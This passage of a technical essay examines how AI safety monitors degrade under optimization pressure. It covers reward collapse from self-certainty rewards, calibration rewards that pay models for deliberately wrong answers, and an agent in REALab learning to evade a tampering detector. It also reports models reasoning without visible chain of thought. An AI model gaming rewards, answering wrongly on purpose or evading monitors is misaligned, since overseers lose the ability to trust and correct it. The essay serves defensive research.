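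The starting model also mattered. With majority voting, the reward agreed with the true answer more than 80% of the time throughout training for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacked the same training on worked examples, agreement fell almost to zero by update 200. The DeepSeek model later collapsed in Jin and colleagues' code experiments. Those experiments used different tasks and rewards, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that stability in one setting is a poor guide to stability in another.

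Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of the number of problems, and reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with He and colleagues'. In Ding's mathematical model, a policy learns many yes-or-no problems through majority voting. Each problem has its own parameter, and all of them share one more, such as a general bias towards "yes". On average, the log-odds of "yes" on a problem change by

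change = (1/N) × push from this problem + λ² × average push from all problems

N is the number of problems, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each one. With three votes per problem, the push is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the current probability of "yes". The push is toward whichever answer is already more likely.

If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", the average push is zero, and each problem sharpens separately. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance, which the shared parameter amplifies while the policy is still undecided on most problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, each one sharpens more slowly, so the shared bias has more time to grow. If it grows enough, the policy gives the same answer to everything, and the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls to chance.

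In simulations with one value of λ, a policy that initially gave its preferred answers a probability of 54% collapsed once there were about 190 problems. At 75%, it took about 8,700 problems. Above 79%, the policy never collapsed, regardless of the number of problems or the length of training.

The claim by He and colleagues concerns whether a model's confidence matches its correctness, while Ding's result depends on how confident the model is at the start. A confident policy in Ding's model "never collapses" in the sense that it avoids giving one answer to everything, but it keeps all its initial mistakes and becomes more certain of them.

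The result also did not hold fully outside the mathematical model. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. One network started with enough confidence that the theory predicted no growth in the shared bias, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The result that confident models never collapse therefore holds in the simplified model, but there is no good reason yet to rely on it for real ones.

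Experiments on the small Transformer did support the idea that shared parameters cause the problem. The network never collapsed when Ding changed its output so that a general bias would cancel out, but it collapsed again when Ding put a shared bias back.

Ding also tried rewarding the network for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. A monitor that checked only for balanced answers would have missed the drop in accuracy.

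### Making the certainty reward harder to satisfy

Lu and colleagues tried to improve the reward without using correct answers. They first ranked the tokens in each answer by self-certainty and based the reward on only part of the ranking. Using the most certain tenth of tokens led to fast gains and then a steep decline, while using the least certain tenth preserved more of the gains and ended at about 60% accuracy. Averaging over the whole answer hides these differences, because a few very certain passages can offset uncertain ones.

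Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), compares answers at several points in the ranking:

1. It discards answers that are too short for the comparison.
2. It ranks the tokens in each remaining answer and takes the average self-certainty in ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least.
3. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
4. An answer earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it does not.
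5. If every answer to a problem earns the same reward, training skips that problem.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the accuracy of Intuitor's answers during training fell from 68.6% midway through to 24.6% at the end. With SIF, it fell from 75.2% to 71.1%. Simpler changes did not keep accuracy high. When the two most certain answers received a reward of 1, accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. When 40% of the answers were randomly discarded, it ended at 15.1%.

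SIF is therefore much more stable over these runs, but it still rewards certainty. Its voting rule might not stop a model from padding its answers. If a model adds text in which every token is more certain than any in the original answer, the average rises in every window except the one with the least certain tokens, so the padded answer wins nine windows out of ten. Accuracy was also declining at the end, so it is unclear what would happen in a longer run.

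### When a calibration reward pays for wrong answers

Another approach is to reward a model for accurately stating how likely it is to be right. The model gives an answer and states its confidence as a number, c. The reward is f(c) if the answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. Unlike Intuitor, this method needs the correct answers during training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that some of these rewards give a model an incentive to answer wrongly, which they call confidence reward hacking.

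One common choice is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

f(c) = −(1 − c)², g(c) = −c²

If a model tries to answer correctly and is right 60% of the time, it does best by stating a confidence of 0.6, which gives an expected reward of −0.24. But it can earn 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

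Adding a reward of 1 for correct answers can solve this, but only if the penalty for poor calibration is small enough. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at a hard question and at an easier one.

| Reward | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Deliberately wrong, confidence near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 1 if correct, plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
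| 1 if correct, plus the Brier score | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, while with the single penalty an honest attempt is always better.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The Brier score alone and a similar logarithmic reward each reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four question sets. Some answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty had a more selective effect on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about supplied texts from which the researchers had removed some sources.

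| Question difficulty | Reward for correctness only | With the doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |

The relative loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. But the same reward hardly affected accuracy on one set of math problems and reduced it to almost zero on another, so an incentive to answer wrongly does not determine how much the model will learn to do so.

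A non-hackable reward has three properties. First, higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong. Second, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Third, its expected reward rises as that chance increases. Tan and colleagues prove that a weaker version of these properties, which allows ties, holds across all confidence values exactly when

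f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change with confidence. The doubled Brier penalty meets the left-hand condition but fails the right-hand one. At a confidence of 0, the reward is −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the single penalty, both rewards are 0.

The non-hackable rewards generally produced about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone. But one reached only 33% on a set of easy math problems, compared with 53% for the correctness reward, so removing the incentive to answer wrongly does not ensure that training will go well.

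The warehouse robot could face a similar incentive if developers rewarded it only for correctly predicting whether it would complete each delivery. It could make every prediction correct by predicting failure and leaving the parcel on the floor.

### From reasoning rewards to safety alarms

The researchers used these signals to improve reasoning, not as safety alarms. Most of the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. As with SMiRL, the pressure was also more direct than the pressure from an alarm that only halts an agent.

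The results therefore apply to an alarm only if developers use its score to train the agent or to choose between versions of it. If the score goes only to a person who can stop the agent, these experiments give no reason to expect the same collapse.

Jin and colleagues recorded their comparison model's self-certainty but rewarded the model only for passing tests. Its self-certainty hardly changed, and remained better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones than that of the model rewarded for self-certainty. Developers may still need to adjust an alarm threshold over time, because self-certainty can change even when it isn't rewarded. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers to math problems also raised the model's self-certainty.

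## Can a monitor be kept clear of optimization pressure?

Jin and colleagues found that certainty remained a more useful signal when they only recorded it than when they rewarded it. The natural response is to protect an alarm from anything that favors its staying quiet. This takes more than leaving the alarm out of the reward, because pressure can also come through halts, shared parameters or the developers' own choices. Each proposed design blocks only some of these routes.

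### Why separate the monitor

Suppose developers train 100 warehouse robots without favoring silent alarms. Twenty robots stop setting off their alarms because they find safer routes, and one stops because a box happens to block its floor sensor, so one of the 21 quiet robots has a blocked sensor. If training does favor silent alarms and 19 more robots learn to block their sensors, half of the quiet robots have blocked sensors. The alarm works the same way in both cases, but its silence is much weaker evidence of safety in the second.

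Wang and colleagues argue that when a world model evaluates a policy, the evidence it provides depends on how independent the model is from the policy and on whether its simulations cover the conditions the policy will meet. A monitor can be independent in one respect but not another, so it helps to ask which optimization pressure each design removes.

| Design | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
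|---|---|---|
| Record the signal but never reward it | Direct reward for a low signal | Rewards lost to halts, and selection of versions with few alarms |
| Freeze a copy of the model | Changes to the monitor while the policy trains | Any search for inputs that the fixed copy misjudges |
| Train a separate model | Updates to the policy that also alter the monitor | Shared sensors and shared gaps in the data |
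| Check against outside facts | Gains from inputs that the agent makes up | Tampering with the check, and dangers it does not measure |
| Use a predictor that takes no actions | The predictor's own gains from changing the world | The agent's search for actions that the predictor misjudges |
| Score an action other than the one taken | An action's power to raise its own score | Corruption that favors particular actions |

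### Recording the signal without rewarding it

The simplest design leaves surprise out of the reward and only logs it or shows it to a person. This removes the incentive to minimize surprise, which SMiRL created on purpose. But if the alarm also halts the robot, the robot still loses deliveries and can gain by blinding its sensor, as in the earlier delivery example.

Developers could remove this gain by crediting the robot with a full delivery whenever an alarm stops it. But then the robot would no longer have any reason to prefer a safer route with fewer alarms. It could also gain by setting off the alarm on purpose. If a full delivery is worth 10, a robot that is running late and expects only 6 from its current delivery would gain 4 this way. The credit should therefore equal what the robot could have expected from the delivery at that moment, which developers would have to estimate accurately.

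Dropping halted deliveries from the training data does not avoid the problem. Many algorithms compare each attempt with an average, so an omitted attempt is in effect treated as average. Training would still favor setting off the alarm over finishing a bad delivery.

### Frozen and separately trained monitors

Freezing a copy of the predictive model keeps later training from changing the monitor, but a policy can still learn to exploit the copy, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did with its frozen scorer.

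A separately trained monitor need not share anything with the policy's network. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, built one for a robot arm whose policy they could ask for actions but could not inspect or change. It measures progress towards finishing the task instead of surprise. For each of ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, they ran the policy 200 times and labelled each run as a success or a failure. The monitor learned a value for each state from these runs:

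value now = (1 − γ) + γ × min(goal signal, value of the next state)

The goal signal is −1 at the end of a successful run and +1 everywhere else, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Taking the minimum carries the −1 back from the goal to earlier steps. With γ at 0.9, the value is −0.80 at the goal, −0.62 one step earlier and −0.46 two steps earlier. In a run that never reaches the goal, it stays at +1. A high value means that this policy is not making progress toward the goal. The alarm averages the outputs of five networks over three time steps, and its threshold starts high because even good runs have a high value in the first few seconds.

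Crosby and colleagues ran each of 3,000 trials with and without the monitor from the same starting conditions, so they knew which runs would have failed without it. The alarm sounded in 94% of those runs and in 16% of the runs that would have succeeded. Since the policy succeeded in 72.6% of trials without the monitor, about 31% of the runs with an alarm would have succeeded anyway. In 50 trials with a real arm opening a lunchbox, all 20 failures followed at least one alarm.

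They also tested the monitor, unchanged, after fine-tuning the policy on its own successful runs. It flagged 87.8% of failures on one task, compared with 86.8% before. This is encouraging evidence that a separate monitor can keep working after a modest update to the policy. However, the fine-tuning did not reward the policy for raising fewer alarms, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would hold up under optimization pressure.

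Pressure did enter the system through the planner, which takes over briefly when the alarm sounds and searches a learned world model for corrective actions. It picks the sequence with the lowest value, and that value comes from the same networks as the alarm. Because the planner selects for low values, a low value after it has acted is weaker evidence of progress than the same value before. Crosby and colleagues note that the planner can also exploit errors in the world model. In a task with a thin wine bottle, the world model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. The success rate on that task fell from 80.3% to 79.3%, although the average over all ten tasks rose to 81.5%.

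The researchers then replaced the value with an estimate of task progress. They say that this kind of estimate can still detect failures well but guides the planner less effectively. On four tasks, the planner rescued 152 failing runs and spoiled 120 good ones with the replacement, compared with 211 and 38 with the original. A signal that detects failures well can therefore still be a poor target for optimization. One precaution would be to train two sets of value networks, one for the planner and one for the alarm.

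A separate network is not fully independent. Crosby and colleagues' monitor and policy receive the same camera images, so a covered camera would affect both. Separate training does not guarantee different mistakes either. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, three predictors all missed the slippery floor.

### Checking against facts the agent does not produce

A monitor is harder to fool when its evidence comes from outside the agent. For language models, He and colleagues distinguish rewards based on a model's own outputs from rewards based on outside facts, such as the next words of a text someone else wrote. They have preliminary evidence that outside checks can avoid collapse. In the warehouse, an outside check could be a strain gauge under the floor panel or a person who inspects a random sample of the robot's crossings.

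Covering the floor sensor does not change what the inspector finds, so inspections can reveal when alarms have dropped but damage has not. Suppose alarms drop from 30 per 1,000 crossings to 5, while inspectors keep finding a damaged panel on 2 of every 50 crossings they check. The robot is probably doing as much damage as before. But 2 in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so inspectors who check this few crossings could easily miss a real improvement.

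Outside checks catch fewer kinds of problems than surprise does. An inspector who looks for damaged panels will miss a leaking pipe, whereas a predictive model might react to the wet floor even if nobody had listed leaks as a danger. Inspections also happen after the crossing, too late to prevent it. They are better suited to auditing an alarm than to replacing it. If developers start to reward good inspection results, they put optimization pressure on the inspections too, and the robot might learn to cross damaged panels only where nobody inspects.

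### Predictors that take no actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part proposes theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by taking all of the plausible theories into account. Used as a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. In simplified form,

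probability of harm = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the warehouse robot proposes to cross the panel. The guardrail assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the panel is sound, 9% to the theory that it is weakened and 1% to the theory that it is cracked. The chance of a harmful fall is 0.1% under the first theory, 20% under the second and 90% under the third. The average, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 2.8%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the crossing even though the risk is only 0.1% under the most likely theory.

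The guardrail improves on a surprise alarm by acting before the robot moves and by including a term for harm in its formula. However, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to unlikely theories. If the guardrail gave the weakened and cracked panels a tenth as much probability, the total would be about 0.4% and the robot could cross.

The agent can also search for such mistakes, even though the guardrail gains nothing from making them. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of dangerous plans, an agent that keeps proposing different dangerous plans will get one approved after about 100 attempts on average. Developers could limit the number of proposals or treat a long run of rejected plans as an alarm.

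People who consider predictive learning safe argue that a pure predictor has no reason to manipulate what it predicts, because in training the outcome is already fixed. When a language model guesses a hidden word, for example, somebody has already written the word, so no guess can change it. Others stress that predictive learning is safe only as long as the predictor cannot influence what it later observes.

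When people act on a forecast, the predictor can influence the outcome. Suppose a model forecasts each morning which warehouse aisle will be busiest, and managers send most of the workers to that aisle. Whichever aisle the model names then becomes the busiest. Each training update still treats the outcome as fixed, so it does not reward the model for causing it. But developers who compare several models and keep the most accurate one would favor models whose forecasts change the managers' behavior the most. A guardrail has a similar problem, because the actions it blocks never produce outcomes that could show it was wrong to block them.

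*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a remedy from earlier work by Armstrong and O'Rourke, in which the system trains only on answers that nobody sees. The warehouse could hide the forecast on one random morning in 20 and train the model only on the hidden forecasts. The managers would lose some forecasts, and the model would learn much more slowly.

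### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Sometimes developers do want feedback to shape an agent, even though the agent can interfere with the feedback. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction, and might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Their method, decoupled approval, uses a related form of separation. In each state, it works as follows:

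1. The policy samples an action to take. It also samples, independently, an action to ask about, called the query.
2. The agent takes the first action, which may tamper with the channel that delivers its scores.
3. A supervisor scores the query. The agent receives that score plus whatever the tampering added.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the score the agent received.

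The supervisor gives an action a score, called approval, based on how desirable the action would be, including its long-term consequences. Because the supervisor has already taken the future into account, the agent tries to maximize only its immediate score. In ordinary training, the agent asks the supervisor to score the action it takes, so an action that tampers with the feedback channel also inflates its own score.

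Suppose an agent can work honestly or tamper, and its supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0. Tampering adds 5 to any score that arrives in the same step. Under ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for honest work and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The next table shows what decoupled training does when the policy currently chooses each action half the time. The last column shows how a simple two-action policy would adjust, calculated by multiplying the received score by 0.5 for a query about honest work and by −0.5 for a query about tampering.

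| Action taken | Query | Approval | Score received | Push towards honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 1 | 6 | +3.0 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the average push is 0.25 towards honest work. Ordinary training includes only the rows where the query matches the action taken, which average a push of 1 towards tampering. More generally, if the policy tampers with probability p, queries about honest work receive 1 + 5p on average and queries about tampering receive 5p, so honest work leads by 1 even when the agent tampers almost all the time.

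### Why the corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruption that adds the same amount to the score whatever the query. Let g be the change in the policy's parameters that would make the query more likely. Then

average update = E[(approval + corruption) × g]

= E[approval × g] + E[corruption] × E[g]

= E[approval × g]

The second line follows because the corruption depends on the action taken, and the policy sampled the query independently of that action. The third line follows because E[g] is zero. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once, and the changes cancel when weighted by how often each query occurs. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. The average update is therefore the same as it would be if nobody could tamper with the scores.

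This works even if the supervisor can't recognize tampering, which is a considerable advantage over a detector that has to recognize every trick the agent might discover. But the effects of tampering cancel only on average. If tampering added 500 instead of 5, the updates in the last two rows would be +250.5 and −250. Their average would still be 0.25, but each update would be about a thousand times that size, and training would need far more data to find the right direction.

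A second version of the method learns an estimated value for each action. The agent asks about some actions more often than others, so the algorithm makes smaller updates for likelier queries. Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between the estimated values converge to the differences in approval, as long as the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action, which neural networks do not do.

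The proofs fail if the corruption depends on the query. Suppose tampering adds 5 only when the query is about tampering. Queries about honest work then receive 1, and queries about tampering receive 5p on average, where p is the probability that the policy tampers. Honest work scores higher while p is below 20%, but above 20% training makes tampering more and more likely. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and consider their assumption that corruption doesn't depend on the query too strong for many real situations. They suspect that a guarantee may still be possible if the agent rarely chooses these actions, as when p is below 20% in the example, but they leave the proof to future work.

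Some violations are less harmful. If tampering replaced every score with 5, queries about honest work would receive 1 − p + 5p on average, and queries about tampering would receive 5p. Honest work would still score higher by 1 − p, but this difference would shrink to zero as tampering became constant. Every score would then be the same, and no algorithm can learn from identical scores.

### Tampering experiments in REALab

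Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes each feedback score. The agent can push or throw these blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple that is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

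| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| True rewards, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, learning action values | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, learning action values | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, adjusting the policy directly | 18% | 13.4 |
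| Decoupled approval, adjusting the policy directly | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent that adjusted its policy directly with decoupled approval disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain by doing so. The other version's tampering rose from 12% to 19% when the researchers removed its correction for frequent queries.

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval rather than decoupling, because an agent that maximizes only its immediate score has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. Agents trained on approval without decoupling still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. In one episode, an agent collected apples until it met a block, threw the block to raise its score, and then resumed collecting. Adding decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

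The experiments also relied on an unusually good supervisor. The approval scores came from a network that the researchers had trained with access to the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor could not answer that many queries and would have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took. The reported figures are averages of two training runs per method.

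The detector's failure is the most relevant result for a safety alarm. The researchers trained a separate network on labelled examples of tampering. Its output reduced the agent's reward, and it ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. So an agent can learn to evade a monitor with separate parameters if the monitor's output affects the agent's reward. The detector looked for tampering rather than surprise, but a surprise alarm might penalize and halt an agent in much the same way.

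### Could decoupling protect a surprise alarm?

Uesato and colleagues did not test surprise alarms, so applying their method to one is an extrapolation. One obstacle is that surprise can't be computed for an action the robot only asks about, because there is no observation to compare with the prediction. Developers could instead score the query by model disagreement, which doesn't require an observation, or ask a supervisor with access to the robot's sensors how safe the action looks.

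When a supervisor judges the robot's actions, decoupling might remove the reward for covering the floor sensor. The supervisor loses the same information whichever action it is asked about, so the robot cannot make covering the sensor look good by doing it. But the supervisor also becomes worse at judging every other action, and training suffers until somebody removes the cover. If developers keep a separate reward for deliveries, the robot can still gain by avoiding halts.

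Disagreement among the models is a less promising score, because it stays low for an action that they all overrate, whatever the robot is doing. Decoupling prevents the action taken from corrupting the query's score, but it cannot correct a score that was already wrong.

### Costs of a separate monitor

A separate monitor has less information about the agent than the agent's own model does, and it loses the benefit that Xu and colleagues' robots gained from shared layers. Crosby and colleagues show that a monitor without access to the policy's internals can still catch most failures, but they needed 200 labelled runs for each simulated task. Their success rate also depended on the design, falling by 8.3 percentage points with one value network instead of five and by 8.5 with a fixed threshold.

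A frozen monitor also goes out of date. After a warehouse changes its flooring, it would raise alarms everywhere, and people would soon ignore it. Developers could run a frozen copy and an updated copy side by side and investigate when they disagree. On the sagging panel, the frozen copy would still report 5.42 nats after the updated copy had dropped to 1.04. An inspector could use the difference to decide where to look, but could not tell from it whether the drop reflected genuine learning. The comparison works only if the policy is not rewarded for keeping the two copies in agreement.

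The extra computation can be small. In the lunchbox experiment, a planning cycle took 108 milliseconds, compared with 180 for the policy to produce its own actions. Even so, the robot took about 20% fewer steps within its time limit. A separate monitor that needs time to collect evidence does not help with failures like Hopper's, where the robot fell before any alarm sounded. Fast hazards may therefore need a simple physical safeguard instead.

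The most serious objection is that developers apply optimization pressure themselves if they retrain an agent until the monitor stops raising alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of unsafe versions and never flags a safe one. If half of all versions are safe, about 9% of those that pass are unsafe. That share rises to about 83% if only 2% of versions are safe, because the developers will usually find a version that the monitor misses before they find a safe one.

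Training a model to avoid a monitor's alarms makes matters worse, because the model can learn to avoid them without changing the behavior the monitor was meant to catch. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to release a system. They also warn that a detector may catch tampering early in training and miss it later, which could lead developers to think the tampering had stopped. A reasonable precaution is to keep a second monitor that nobody consults during development, use it once before release, and look for the cause if it raises an alarm. If developers keep retraining until the second monitor stops raising alarms, it too becomes part of the selection process.

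### How far developers trust monitors in December 2026

Developers of language models have another signal to protect: the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which a monitor can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring it alongside existing safety methods. The paper also warns that this monitoring may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

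Developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization. The reviewer is separate from the agent, but two similar models may still share blind spots. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

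Newer models can do more reasoning than earlier ones without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

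These changes strengthen the case for reading a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this activity as the long lists of numbers a model computes between reading words and producing them, and presents a method for translating the numbers into text. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had become more concerned that outputs and written reasoning would reveal less of what models are thinking. The company had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

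Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated internal activity, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. AISI also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

A monitor that reads an agent's internal activity has the same kind of access as the agent's own surprise signal, because it reads the network that produces the behavior. Reading that activity puts no optimization pressure on it, but any further training of the agent can change it. Developers therefore have to keep checking the monitor against known cases of bad behavior, even if they never reward the agent for not triggering it.
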